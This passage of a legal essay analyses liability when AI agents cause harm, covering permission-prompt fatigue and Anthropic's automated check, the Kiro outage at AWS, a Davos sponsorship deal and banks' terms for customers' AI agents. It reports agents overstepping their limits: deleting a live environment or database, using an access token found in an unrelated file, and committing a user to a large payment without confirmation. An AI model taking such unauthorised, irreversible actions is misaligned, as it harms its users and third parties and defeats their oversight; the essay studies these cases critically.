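These experiments used simulated harm. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files, including accidents, demonstrated attacks and weaknesses that had not yet hurt anyone. Failures of user review contributed to 105 of them. Automatic approval was a factor in 80 and an uninformative prompt in 31, with some overlap. Where harm occurred and the outcome was known, 40% of cases were unrecoverable. People are more likely to post about disasters than near misses, so these reports can't be used to estimate how often accidents happen, but they do show that uninformative prompts and automatic approvals have contributed to real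 losses.

### A failure the developer has measured

Anthropic would find it hard to argue, under section 447 of the Restatement, that it did not expect users to approve commands carelessly. Its *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) introduced an alternative to constant prompting, a sandbox that limits the files and network addresses an agent can reach. The next month, InfoQ (2025) reported that the company had identified approval fatigue as a problem with prompts. In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gave the approval rate for prompts as 93%. Another of the company's posts that year called reliance on users' approval "fallible".

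By August the developer had the results of the experiment, in which 86% of testers approved a clearly dangerous command. It would be odd to call such an approval "highly extraordinary" when most testers gave it. The developer would find it just as hard to meet Lord Lowry's test in *McIlveen*, which requires that an inspection be certain to happen and to reveal the defect.

Other developers of coding agents would probably have to consider these findings, because courts generally expect a manufacturer to keep up with research in its field. The findings are less relevant to products that rarely show prompts, because someone who sees one prompt a month, asking for example whether to cancel their home insurance, has had no chance to tire of them.

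Using a company's research against it might discourage companies from doing research, but a developer can't escape liability by avoiding tests, because negligence also covers risks it should have known about. In the United States, Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence also gives developers some protection. A plaintiff injured in 2025 generally could not use the later introduction of the automated check to prove that the earlier product was defective or its developer negligent, but could use it to show that a check was feasible if the developer denied it. The rule would not protect the developer in a case about an accident that happened after the check was available.

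The check could also help a plaintiff prove a design defect, since it is a safer design already used in a working product. In August Anthropic stopped charging most subscribers for the small amount of extra computing the check uses. To prove causation, a plaintiff could argue that the check would more likely than not have prevented the loss, because in the experiment it blocked 800 of the 910 commands (88%) that testers had approved.

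That argument is less secure when the danger is not obvious. In March, Anthropic tested the check on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted, and the check missed 17% of them. In most of the misses that the company examined, the check had detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had consented to. For example, it might treat a request to clean up some code as permission to overwrite the project's history. The bakery's programmer had asked the agent to delete files, and the check might have treated that as consent to a command aimed one directory too high.

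A plaintiff could also point to other designs, such as the prompt that Hossain and colleagues tested. Zhong and colleagues built a file system that holds an agent's changes until the user accepts them. On 112 routine tasks, agents using it succeeded as often as before with fewer interruptions. It would have protected the bakery's records even if the programmer had approved the command without reading it, as long as the programmer noticed the loss before accepting the changes. But it could not undo a password leak.

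### Burden, probability and loss

In a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose, the American judge Learned Hand expressed negligence as a formula. A party is negligent if it fails to take a precaution whose burden (B) is less than the probability of harm (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L), or B < P × L. In *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, Htin applies this formula to people who supervise AI.

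Suppose, using invented figures, that one prompt in 1,000 shows a dangerous command and that each dangerous command that runs causes a $50,000 loss. If people miss 86.4% of dangerous commands, as the testers did, the expected loss over 1,000 prompts is 0.864 × $50,000, or $43,200. If the check misses 11%, the expected loss is $5,500. Replacing human review with the check would save an expected $37,700.

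The burden is the total cost of the check. Suppose each command costs one cent to check, or $10 per 1,000. In Anthropic's March tests, the check wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions, or about four in 1,000. If each false alarm wastes $5 of a programmer's time, that adds $20. A developer that left out the check would save $30 per 1,000 commands but impose an expected cost of $37,700 on others. The check would cost more than it saved only if fewer than about one in 1.25 million commands were dangerous.

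The comparison depends heavily on how well people review commands. The table keeps the same invented frequency and loss but uses miss rates from several tests.

| Reviewer and test | Dangerous commands missed | Expected loss per 1,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's testers, overall | 86.4% | $43,200 |
| Anthropic's testers, after 50 or more prompts | About 95% | $47,500 |
| Players of the browser game, obviously destructive commands | 11.7% | $5,850 |
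| Automated check, the testers' commands | 11% | $5,500 |
| Automated check, 52 real unrequested actions | 17% | $8,500 |

The tests used different commands, so the table can't be used to rank the reviewers. But an alert programmer may well be about as good as the check. Anthropic itself wrote in March that the check was "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure".

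The formula can also apply to the programmer. Reading each prompt properly might take an extra 20 seconds, which comes to about $333 per 1,000 prompts for someone paid $60 an hour. If careful reading made the programmer as reliable as the game's players, it would prevent more than $37,000 in expected losses. On these figures, a programmer who approves commands without reading them is negligent too.

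The weak point in that calculation is that $333 pays for the programmer's time but doesn't guarantee attention. Htin argues that the burden of checking an AI system "approaches infinity" when the system detects patterns that people cannot see. That doesn't apply to a delete command, which a programmer can read. But if people lose concentration over hundreds of prompts however hard they try, the true burden is much higher than their wages. Htin would hold the cheapest avoider of the loss liable, and the higher burden strengthens the case that this is the developer, whose $30 precaution works as well on the last prompt as on the first.

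Htin also argues that a high-stakes system should count as defective if it lacks "friction", meaning steps that slow people down and keep them alert. Anthropic's figures complicate this idea, because permission prompts are a form of friction and testers noticed less as they saw more of them. In Htin's own, more demanding example, a judge would have to enter reasons for a sentence before seeing the software's risk score. A coding agent could similarly make the programmer type a folder's name before the agent deletes it, though this too would soon become a habit if the agent required it for every file.

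A court is unlikely to do these calculations. American judges usually tell juries only to decide what a reasonable person or company would have done, and nobody knows how often dangerous commands really occur. The formula is useful mainly because it shows which facts the parties would argue about.

### The developer's side

A developer can first point out that an average is weak evidence about the programmer in a particular lawsuit. Nearly half of the people Salerno and colleagues surveyed said they read requests carefully, and 76.6% said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. If the log shows that the bakery's programmer refused three commands that afternoon and spent a minute on the one that caused the harm, the experiment does not prove that this approval was nominal. It would then matter whether the prompt showed enough to reveal the mistake.

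The rejected plans also help the developer's case, because users who turn down 39% of plans have the authority to refuse and the confidence to use it. They may also supervise agents in ways that approval prompts don't capture. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* reported that experienced users approve more actions automatically but also interrupt the agent more often. On this view, a low refusal rate partly reflects a sensible decision to watch the work instead of inspecting each command. But a programmer can interrupt an action only while it is running, and a deletion may take less than a second.

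The developer has its best argument against users who turn the prompts off. The command-line option for doing so is called "dangerously skip permissions", which makes the risk clear. If these users lose their own files, a jury could fairly assign them much of the fault. Claude Code also does not auto-approve certain actions in any mode, although Anthropic's documentation notes that users who bypass prompts can turn off the prompt for dangerous deletion commands.

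A plaintiff could answer that the prompts themselves led people to turn them off. According to Anthropic's announcement, Gusto, a payroll software company, adopted the automated check because permission fatigue was leading its engineers to bypass permission checks altogether. A developer that knows a quarter of sessions start without prompts cannot reasonably treat prompts as its main protection for others, such as the bakery, that did not choose to turn them off.

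New sessions on most paid plans began using the check by default in August 2026, and according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), later versions start with it on every plan. This changes the dispute because when the check makes a mistake, as it did with 116 of the commands in the experiment, nobody has clicked "yes" to that command. The developer can no longer blame a careless approval, though it can argue that it took reasonable care by using a check that outperformed people.

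It can also cite its advice that users should still review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. This is good advice, because someone examining one important change is likely to be more alert than someone answering a sixtieth prompt. The advice would count more against a programmer who had read it and knew the bakery's server was live than against one who had just left the default setting unchanged.

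## An engineer's standing permission: the Kiro outage at Amazon

A coding agent does not have to stop for approval if somebody has already given it permission to act. This seems to have happened in December 2025 at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business. Engineers let Kiro, a coding agent that AWS sells, change a live system, and a tool that customers used went down. Amazon blamed "user error". AWS had developed the agent, deployed it and employed the engineers, so no other company could share the blame.

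### Two accounts of the outage

The Financial Times reported the outage in February 2026, citing four people familiar with the matter. According to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, these people said Kiro had decided to "delete and recreate the environment", meaning the computing resources that the tool ran on. AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the engineers who used them and gave the tools the same access. The engineers did not need a second person's approval, which AWS would normally have required.

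In a published rebuttal, Amazon traced the outage to a "misconfigured role". In a cloud system, a role is a set of access rights that determines what a person or program can change. The company told the newspaper that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected".

| Point | Employees, as the Financial Times reported them | Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| Kiro's part | It chose to delete and recreate the environment | Its involvement was "a coincidence" |
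| Main cause | Engineers let an AI agent fix a problem without intervening | A misconfigured role, which could cause the same problem with any tool or by hand |
| Duration | 13 hours | "Brief" |
| Effect | Interrupted a system that customers used | Interrupted Cost Explorer, which tracks cloud spending, in one of 39 regions, and prompted no customer inquiries |
| Other outages | At least one more, involving Amazon Q Developer, another AI coding tool | None at AWS |

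The two accounts conflict less than they appear to. Both describe an engineer with broad access and a limited interruption in mid-December. In its rebuttal, Amazon did not say how long the interruption lasted or deny that Kiro deleted the environment. The accounts do disagree about the facts of the second outage, but only narrowly, because Amazon later told GeekWire that the incident had happened elsewhere in the company.

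Amazon's point about other tools shows that the role was a factual cause, since narrower access would have prevented the deletion. Kiro's choice may also have been a cause, because an engineer fixing the same problem by hand might have tried something less drastic, and the excessive access would then have done no harm. Both the role and the choice could pass the "but for" test, like the faulty command and the click in the bakery case.

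AWS responded with staff training and mandatory peer review for "production access" (access to live systems). These measures are consistent with the claim of user error, because a company that expects people to make mistakes has good reason to involve a second person, though The Decoder thought they fit poorly with it. But the engineer had not decided to let people work without that review. Amazon's wording leaves it unclear whether a colleague now reviews every change or only the decision to grant access. If only the decision is reviewed, two people would have approved the access and still nobody might look at the deletion.

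### Was the engineer a moral crumple zone?

Elish's concept of the moral crumple zone fits Amazon's explanation better than it fits what happened to the engineer. Blaming "user error" protects the reputation of a product that AWS sells, and directs attention to one person's mistake rather than the company's decisions about access and review.

But much of the press blamed the software, whereas early coverage of Three Mile Island blamed the operators. Gizmodo's *Amazon Reportedly Pins the Blame for AI-Caused Outage on Humans* treated the company's explanation as an attempt to shift blame. Amazon did not name the engineer, and no punishment seems to have become public. The "user" who made the error may not have been the person running Kiro, because somebody else may have set up the role.

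Amazon described responsibility more fairly after a series of outages on its shopping site in March 2026. It told reporters that only one of them involved AI and that its systems had "allowed an engineering team user error to have broader impact" than it should have. That explanation is consistent with both a careless engineer and a badly protected system. Nolan (2026), in *An AI agent destroyed this coder’s entire database*, quotes the explanation and an anonymous Amazon engineer who said some people rely on AI so much that they stop reviewing code altogether.

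Nolan also describes a case in which the user had more control. Alexey Grigorev was using Claude Code to update a website when a setup mistake on his new laptop led the agent to erase the live system, including years of course data. He recovered the data with help from AWS and wrote that he had "over-relied on the AI agent". Grigorev had chosen to let the agent make the changes from start to finish, so it was reasonable for him to accept some of the blame. An AWS engineer whose employer sets the access and review rules is less to blame, unless the engineer ignored those rules or knew the access was too broad.

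The label "user error" would have made little difference to AWS customers who lost money in the December outage. Employers are normally liable for their employees' negligence, so a customer could have sued AWS whether the engineer, Kiro or both were at fault, subject to the terms of their contract. The label would matter far more if an engineer at another company had the same accident with Kiro, because AWS would then be only the developer and could argue that the company that configured the agent badly should bear the loss.

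California's AB 316, which stops defendants from blaming an AI system's autonomy for the harm, took effect on January 1, 2026, according to EPIC's *California Tech Legislation Roundup*. Under the text in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, defendants can still raise other defences and present evidence on causation, foreseeability and other people's comparative fault. A developer may therefore still argue that an engineer's approval was a superseding cause.

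### Access and consent

"Permission" here can mean the access a role gives an agent, such as the ability to delete a live environment, or a person's standing consent for the agent to act without asking. A cleaner may have a key to every room in a house even though the owner has not agreed to let the cleaner empty the study. Amazon's explanation is about the agent's access and does not establish what the engineer had agreed to.

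The public accounts do not reveal how the deletion got past Kiro's approval step. The engineer may have approved that command, told Kiro earlier to trust commands of that kind, or turned the prompts off. One senior employee said engineers had let the agent work "without intervention", which suggests a standing permission, but Amazon has not published the log.

AWS said that by default Kiro "requests authorization before taking any action". But Kiro's *Privacy and security*, updated in August 2026, says that the default mode applies file changes immediately and lets the user review and reverse them afterwards. Commands need approval by default, unless the user has marked them as trusted. This later documentation does not show how the AWS engineers had set up Kiro eight months earlier.

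Trusting a command could authorise more than the user realised. Kiro's *Terminal integration* describes an older system in which a prompt included the option "Run and Trust". The software checked only whether a later command began with a trusted pattern. A user who trusted everything that began with "npm", a tool for installing software packages, might think they had approved only package installations, but Kiro would also run any other command that the agent attached to the end.

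Kiro's developers have since narrowed this gap. The newer system described in Kiro's *Permissions* splits a combined command into its parts and checks each one. When users select "Always allow", they choose which commands the rule covers and whether it applies for one session, in one project, or everywhere. This makes the standing permission a better record of what the user wanted, though many people will probably accept the suggested pattern without thinking about everything it might match.

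A court could reasonably interpret a standing permission by what the user would have understood from the choice on the screen, rather than by how much the software's matching rule covered. This would not excuse every user. The older documentation warned that dangerous commands would run if they matched a trusted pattern, and recommended a list of commands that should always require approval. Separate AWS guidance on a setting that trusts every tool tells users to limit the agent's access and never to use the setting in production. If the engineers turned off all prompts despite knowing this, "user error" would fairly describe part of what went wrong. If their managers expected them to work that way, the managers would bear much of the responsibility.

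### Yao's framework

*Acting with AI*, by Yiheng Yao of Stanford University, offers a more systematic way to decide what a user authorised. It draws on the philosopher Michael Bratman, who argued that people act jointly when their plans fit together and each responds to what the other does. People often treat an AI agent as a competent partner and supervise it less, so harm can occur when the agent's steps depart from what the user had in mind. Yao does not claim that AI agents share plans in Bratman's sense.

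Yao divides interactions into three types and compares each with an area of existing law. In pure tool use, a person controls every step, as with a calculator, and the ordinary rules on product defects and warnings apply. In collaborative planning, the person and the agent both shape the action. In autonomous drift, the agent pursues a goal that nobody gave it. Yao compares drift to an employee's "frolic", a departure from the job so complete that the employer is no longer liable. The user would owe nothing, and the developer would be strictly liable, even without proof of carelessness.

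Collaborative planning takes two forms. If a person sets a goal and the agent chooses how to reach it, Yao compares the agent to an independent contractor, whose client is generally not liable for methods the client did not control. If the agent gives advice and a person carries it out, Yao compares the person to a professional who consults an expert. The professional has to question the advice, but can do so only if the expert is open about where the advice comes from and how uncertain it is.

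One of Amazon's March outages is an example of the second form. Wharton's *Governing AI Agents* quotes the company's explanation that an engineer had followed "inaccurate advice" that an agent inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Under Yao's approach, a court would assign the engineer more of the fault for not checking the advice if the agent had shown where it came from and how old the page was.

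To classify a harmful step, a court would put four questions to the log:

- Did a person give the agent an overall goal?
- Does a chain of stated subgoals or actions connect that goal to the harmful step?
- Did the step fall within the agent's declared capabilities and the permissions it had?
- Did the step cross a high-risk boundary without confirmation, because it was irreversible, affected third parties, had legal consequences or lay outside the user's ordinary environment?

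Yao would require developers to build agents that describe any high-risk action and get explicit confirmation before taking it. Users could relax this requirement by choosing an autonomous mode, but this waiver could count against them only if it was "informed, specific, and risk-proportional". Even then, it would not cover every legally significant act.

### A sponsorship in Davos

Yao's clearest example comes from a March 2026 New York Times report. Sebastian Heyneman asked an AI agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent contacted people connected with the event and negotiated with a Swiss businessman. By morning it had agreed that Heyneman would pay 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000, for a corporate sponsorship. Heyneman said he could not pay, and the organisers threatened to bar him. He eventually paid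 nearly €4,000 to attend.

The table applies the four questions to Heyneman's agent and to Kiro. The answers for Kiro are provisional because they rely on press reports and Amazon's statements.

| Question | Davos | Kiro |
|---|---|---|
| Was there a human goal? | Yes, a speaking slot or meetings | Yes, fixing a problem |
| Do the agent's steps connect it to the harm? | Probably, because sponsorship can buy access to an event | Probably, because rebuilding a faulty environment can repair it |
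| Did the agent have permission? | Heyneman had not authorised a sponsorship, but his technical settings are unknown | The role allowed the deletion, but Amazon had not expected the role to be so broad |
| Was the step high-risk and unconfirmed? | Yes, it committed him to a large payment | It was high-risk, but Amazon has not disclosed whether Kiro asked first |

In both cases the agent pursued a person's goal by means the person may not have approved. Yao would not count the sponsorship as drift, because it was still a way to get Heyneman into Davos. The developer, the maker of the agent's tools or the deployer could be liable for letting the agent make financial commitments without a spending limit or a confirmation prompt. Heyneman would share the fault if he had knowingly given the agent general authority to sign contracts or make payments, but a request to arrange meetings does not amount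 to that. His damages might still be modest, since he got to attend the event for his €4,000.

The result for the AWS engineer would depend on the waiver. Permission to "make changes" is not specific enough to cover the deletion of a live environment. Amazon's explanation also makes it harder to call the waiver informed, because an engineer who did not know how broad the role was could hardly have consented to Kiro using all of it. Amazon's best answer would be evidence that the engineer knew about the access, understood that Kiro would inherit it, and chose to let Kiro work unsupervised anyway.

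Awkwardly, the comparison with an independent contractor reduces the user's liability when the user controls less. An engineer who reads every command controls the agent's methods and might be liable for missing a bad one, while one who gives Kiro a vague goal and leaves it unattended has no such control. Yao's rule on waivers partly corrects this, since the second engineer may have knowingly accepted the risk. But a court would also have to ask whether delegating the task so loosely was careless. Otherwise, users would have a reason not to check the agent's commands.

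### Logs and confirmation prompts

Yao relies heavily on logs, which the developer or deployer usually controls. Yao recognises this conflict of interest and would require records that reveal tampering. If records were missing or selective, a court could assume that the missing material would have hurt the company that kept them, or make that company prove its case. These remedies help someone who has already sued. In the Kiro case, AWS held both the log and the internal review of the outage, and no known lawsuit has forced it to disclose either.

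Amazon's descriptions of an incident cannot replace a log. Nolan cites a CNBC report that an internal Amazon document about the March outages originally mentioned "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor, but that somebody deleted the reference before staff were due to discuss the document. The deletion may have corrected a mistake, but outsiders cannot tell without the records the document was based on.

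Even a complete log can mislead a court about how a harmful step relates to a goal. An agent's stated subgoals are text generated by a language model, which can produce a plausible reason for almost anything. If Kiro had written "recreate environment to clear fault", the deletion would look like a means to the engineer's goal. This matters because the engineer might share liability for a badly chosen means but would have none for drift. Courts should therefore give more weight to what the agent did and what the engineer could see than to the agent's stated reasons.

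Requiring confirmation before every high-risk act also means more prompts. Nearly any change to a live cloud service could affect third parties, so an AWS engineer might have to confirm actions all day. Yao concedes that users may get used to these prompts and calls for experiments. Anthropic's August 2026 study, in which most testers approved a plainly dangerous command, suggests this is a serious weakness. A prompt might have recorded the engineer's consent to the deletion without preventing it, and would have given Amazon a stronger case for user error.

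Adding a second approver could help if that person has time to examine the change. After the March outages, the Financial Times reported that senior engineers would have to sign off on AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues. Amazon denied requiring this (Rogelberg, 2026, *‘Proceed with caution’*). Such a rule could leave a few senior engineers with a queue of changes, and they would be as likely as anyone else to tire of approving them.

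Yao's confirmation requirement allows for spending limits, previews and sandboxes as well as prompts. A 500-franc spending limit would have protected Heyneman while he slept, provided it also stopped the agent from promising money it could not spend.

Another AWS team now limits Kiro's access in a similar way. *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026) describes an agent that investigates alarms on the live service behind Kiro. In one incident, it produced a diagnosis in under 14 minutes, and the on-call engineer read it and decided what to do next. About 97% of the agent's tool calls only read information. Its access to AWS accounts is read-only, so it cannot make the kind of repair the engineers wanted in December, but it also cannot delete a live environment, even if a tired engineer approves the deletion.

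## Shoppers and account holders who authorise an agent's payments

A spending limit caps how much an agent can waste, but it doesn't determine who pays for a bad purchase below the limit. Suppose a music fan in Portland, Maine, asks an AI agent to buy a ticket to a band's show there. The band is also playing in Portland, Oregon, and the agent buys a $300 non-refundable ticket to the Oregon show.

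In one version of the story, the agent shows the fan a confirmation screen ("1 ticket, Portland, Saturday, $300, non-refundable. Buy?") and the fan taps "yes". In the other, the fan has given the agent standing permission to spend up to $400 on tickets, and it buys this one overnight. Either way, the fan could ask the seller to cancel the sale, the bank to return the money, or the agent's developer to cover the loss. Different rules govern each request, and a fan whose claims against the seller and the bank fail may still have one against the developer.

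### Is the fan bound to the seller?

The *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), a model law from the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws, covers the sale itself. Every US state except New York has adopted it, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. The Act defines an "electronic agent" as a program that a person uses to start or answer a transaction without reviewing each step. The official comments describe such a program as a tool, and the person who uses a tool is generally responsible for the results.

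Under section 14, two electronic agents can form a contract even if no person knew what the agents were doing. A person can also form a contract with an electronic agent by doing something they are free to refuse to do and have reason to know will complete the deal. According to the comments, the intention a contract needs comes from programming and using the machine.

The seller's website is also an electronic agent, so the overnight purchase is a contract that two machines formed for the fan and the seller. The fan cannot escape it just because no person reviewed it. The seller has an even stronger case on the confirmed purchase because the fan chose to go ahead. Federal law, which also applies in New York, recognises contracts formed by electronic agents as long as the agent's action is legally attributable to the person it binds.

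The fan's best reply is that the purchase was not the fan's act. Section 9 attributes an electronic record to a person if it was "the act of the person", which the comments treat as including acts by that person's electronic agent. But their example is a computer that orders goods when stock information falls within set parameters, and they do not discuss a program that departs from its instructions. The drafters foresaw in 1999 that software might one day learn and act autonomously, and suggested that courts could then interpret the definition of an electronic agent accordingly.

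A court might use that freedom to help the fan, but the seller has a strong argument against it. The seller received an ordinary ticket order from an agent the fan had chosen, and had no way to know what the fan had told the agent.

### Errors made with someone else's software

Section 10(2) of the Act lets some buyers undo a mistake. Suppose the fan skips the agent, buys from the seller's chatbot and types "11" instead of "1", and the chatbot charges $3,300 at once. The fan can cancel because the chatbot is another person's electronic agent and gave no opportunity to prevent or correct the mistake. The fan has to report the mistake promptly, take reasonable steps to return the tickets, and not have used or benefited from them. The seller cannot remove this right in its terms of sale.

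The rule fits this case poorly because it covers errors that an individual makes with the electronic agent "of another person". The fan gave a correct instruction, and the fan's own agent misread it. Under the comments, a machine's mistake is a "system error", which is normally left to the law of mistake. Even if the fan had typed "Oregon" by accident, they would have made the error with their own agent, not the seller's.

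Section 10 deals with errors in messages between the parties to a transaction, and the remedy is to return whatever the other party supplied. The fan could argue that the agent belongs to the developer, which runs it on its own servers, but the developer did not supply the ticket. The argument would be more convincing if the developer also ran the shop.

This limit fits the rule's purpose, which is to give businesses that sell through machines a reason to build in safeguards. A ticket seller can add a confirmation screen to its own website, but it cannot make the fan's agent check with the fan.

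If a seller adds such a screen, section 10(2) no longer applies to its customers, whether or not they read the screen. This rule is more favourable to the designer than the ruling in *Lowe v. Cerner*, where the surgeon's chance to check the list did not end the case. Still, the comments describe a screen "setting forth all the information the individual initially approved". A screen that hid the number of tickets would fit that description poorly, and a buyer could argue that it gave no real opportunity to correct the mistake.

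The fan tapped a confirmation on a different screen, which the developer designed and the seller never saw. That screen did not name the state, which may matter in a claim against the developer but gives the fan no right against the seller.

That leaves the general law of mistake. A buyer who alone is mistaken can usually cancel only if the buyer does not bear the risk of the mistake and the seller caused it or had reason to know of it, or if enforcing the sale would be unconscionable. An order for 400 seats in one name might give a seller reason to know of a mistake, but an order for one seat in Oregon would not, so the fan is probably bound in both versions.

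### Must the bank return the money?

Suppose the fan paid by debit card. Regulation E, which implements the federal Electronic Fund Transfer Act, limits consumers' losses from unauthorised transfers out of their accounts. It defines a transfer as unauthorised if someone other than the consumer initiates it "without actual authority" and the consumer receives no benefit from it (BankersOnline, *Part 1005*).

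There is an important exception when the consumer has given someone an "access device", which the CFPB, the federal consumer finance regulator, defines as a card, code or other means of access that the consumer can use to make transfers. That person's transfers do not count as unauthorised until the consumer tells the bank that they are no longer allowed.

The confirmed ticket was clearly an authorised payment. The overnight ticket is less clear, but the fan probably loses either way. If the agent is only a tool, the fan initiated the transfer. If a court decides that the developer initiated it, the fan had given the developer access. The regulation's official commentary makes a consumer fully liable when a family member or co-worker exceeds the authority the consumer gave, unless the consumer has already notified the bank. An agent that buys a ticket for the wrong city seems to have exceeded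 its authority in much the same way.

Bankers disagree about how agents affect their liability. The Consumer Bankers Association, which represents retail banks, has warned that the federal limit on consumers' liability may not apply when agents are involved. In *New Reg E Liability*, Lande (2026) warned banks that agents could dramatically increase their liability.

Each could be right about different payments. A customer who hands over a password has furnished access, so the exception applies. An agent might instead find a card number saved on the customer's computer and use it without permission, much as the coding agent at PocketOS used an access token it found in an unrelated file. That customer has a better argument that nobody had authority to make the payment, though the bank could still reply that the agent was the customer's tool.

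A separate federal rule limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorised use of a credit card to $50, but it does not protect a cardholder who gave the user authority. A Citibank credit card agreement requires cardholders to pay for transactions by anyone they let use the account, even if the cardholder did not intend to be responsible. Banks had therefore placed this kind of risk on customers before they wrote terms for AI agents.

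### What Citi, PNC and Citizens changed

Banks had detected personal AI agents operating in customers' accounts by October 2026, according to CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts*. Albu (2026) reported in *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* that Citi did not allow outside agents to log in or make transactions, and that JPMorgan Chase planned to block them. Bank of America wanted a human to approve money leaving an account, so a standing permission would not have been enough.

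In November, Citi (2026) added a section on outside AI agents to its online user agreement. It cautions customers against using them, and then sets out what happens if they do:

- Citi treats everything the agent does in the account as authorised by the customer.
- The customer is responsible if the agent misreads an instruction, does something unintended or exceeds its authority, "except as otherwise permitted under applicable law".
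- If the customer's login details leak from the agent, Citi also treats whatever the new holder does with them as authorised.
- Citi accepts no duty to investigate whether the agent had authority, even if its actions conflict with the customer's instructions.

The section does not apply to AI tools that Citi provides. Citi can control the design of its own tools, which is a reasonable ground for treating them differently, but the exemption also gives customers a reason to prefer Citi's software to a competitor's. Customers accept changes to the agreement by continuing to use online banking, so some will accept this section without reading it.

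*AI Agent Liability* (Inteligencia, 2026) summarises a TechCrunch report of November 18 that PNC had changed its terms that day and that Citizens had emailed customers a similar warning. The banks reportedly will not reverse transactions that automated assistants initiate, even mistaken ones. TechCrunch did not establish whether PNC or Citizens exempts its own agents, as Citi does.

The table compares Citi's new section with Regulation E. The middle column gives the likely result, because the regulation does not mention AI agents.

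| What happened | Regulation E | Citi's new section |
|---|---|---|
| The customer confirmed the payment | Authorised | Authorised |
| The agent misread an instruction or exceeded a limit | Probably authorised, because the customer gave it access | The customer is responsible, subject to applicable law |
| The agent went on paying after the customer told the bank to stop accepting its transfers | Probably unauthorised, unless the agent counts as the customer's own tool or the customer benefited | Authorised, with no exception for such a notice |
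| A thief used login details stolen from the agent's developer | Probably unauthorised, because the customer did not furnish them to the thief | Authorised |

Citi's terms therefore add little in the concert ticket example, where the rule already favours the bank. They matter most to a customer whose agent leaks a password. Under Regulation E, a customer who reports stolen login details within two business days of learning of the theft generally loses no more than $50. Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Consumer Liability for Unauthorized Transactions Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act* explains that the bank cannot charge the customer for an unauthorised transfer unless it has first disclosed the liability rules, how to report a problem, and which days it counts as business days.

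Citi could not remove these protections by contract, because the Electronic Fund Transfer Act does not let consumers waive their rights under it. The Act also requires the bank to prove that a disputed transfer was authorised. Regulation E requires it to investigate when a customer reports an unauthorised transfer, even if the agreement disclaims any duty to do so. Citi's agreement qualifies the sentence about the agent's errors with a reference to applicable law, but not the one about leaked login details. A customer who read only the agreement could easily give up a valid claim.

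The banks have a fair complaint, since they did not choose the agent and cannot see its instructions. Making them refund every purchase where an agent misunderstood a request would also invite false claims from customers who regretted buying something. But these are better reasons to make customers pay for an agent's mistakes than to make them pay for theft.

Regulators have begun to examine the terms, as PYMNTS's *Regulators Take Closer Look at Banks’ Agentic AI Policies* (2026) reported on December 7. The next day, PYMNTS's *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (2026) reported that the state was examining whether major banks were unfairly shifting liability for such losses to customers. Neither report described a penalty or an order to change the terms. Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom* reports that financial services lawyers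 expect agents to test consumer protection law and possibly lead to litigation.

Businesses have less protection because Regulation E covers only accounts people hold mainly for personal, family or household purposes. If the bakery's agent paid the wrong supplier, the bakery would depend mostly on state law and its contract with the bank. Truist's *Service agreement updates to Online and Mobile Banking* lists a new section on clients' AI agents in its business agreement, effective January 14, 2027.

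### Records of what the shopper allowed

Many of these disputes would be easier to settle if the bank knew what the customer had asked for. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) notes that a bank may see what a shopping agent spent without seeing what the shopper authorised. Card networks have started to build systems for such purchases. American Banker's *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn* mentions Mastercard's Agent Pay, which lets approved agents make card transactions, but reports that banks still don't know how to confirm an agent's authority or who should bear the loss when it makes a mistake.

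Google's Agent Payments Protocol, published in September 2025, records consent in signed digital documents called mandates. When the shopper is present, the seller lists the exact items and price in a "cart mandate" and the shopper signs it with a cryptographic key. A shopper who will be absent can sign an "intent mandate" that describes what the agent may buy and under what conditions. A separate "payment mandate" can show the card network and the bank that an agent took part and whether the shopper was present.

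For the confirmed ticket, a cart mandate would prove that the fan's key had signed for a particular show, but not that the fan had noticed the city. If the screen showed only "Portland" while the signed data included the hall's full Oregon address, the record would make the fan's consent look better informed than it was. The seller and the bank could still rely on the record, since neither designed the agent's screen.

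In the overnight ticket example, an intent mandate that named Maine would be excellent evidence that the agent had exceeded its instructions. It might help the fan little in a dispute with the bank, since the fan had given the agent access, but it would be much more useful against the developer. A seller that had received the mandate before the sale would also find it harder to claim it had no reason to know of the mistake.

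In the protocol's original version, the shopping agent writes the mandate's description of what the shopper wants, and the shopper confirms it. If the agent had shortened "Portland, Maine" to "Portland" and the fan had signed without noticing, the agent's misunderstanding would have become part of the evidence of the fan's consent. A safer record would also include the fan's original words.

### Does the developer still answer for the agent?

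Neither the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act nor Regulation E determines what the developer owes the fan. Calling the agent a tool makes the fan responsible to the seller, but it does not excuse the developer. Similarly, a builder who has to pay for damage caused by a faulty drill can still make a claim against the drill's manufacturer.

The fan's main difficulty is that the loss is purely financial. Courts in most states do not allow a product liability or negligence claim when a defective product has caused its buyer only financial loss. The fan would probably have to rely on the contract with the developer, a warranty, or a consumer protection statute that forbids misleading claims.

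The developer's promises about confirmations therefore matter a great deal. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent in July 2025, it told users the agent would ask for permission before actions with real-world consequences, such as purchases. If an agent marketed with that promise bought a ticket without asking, its user could argue that the developer had broken the promise or misled its customers. A user who had deliberately turned confirmations off could not make that complaint but could still object that the agent had bought the wrong thing.

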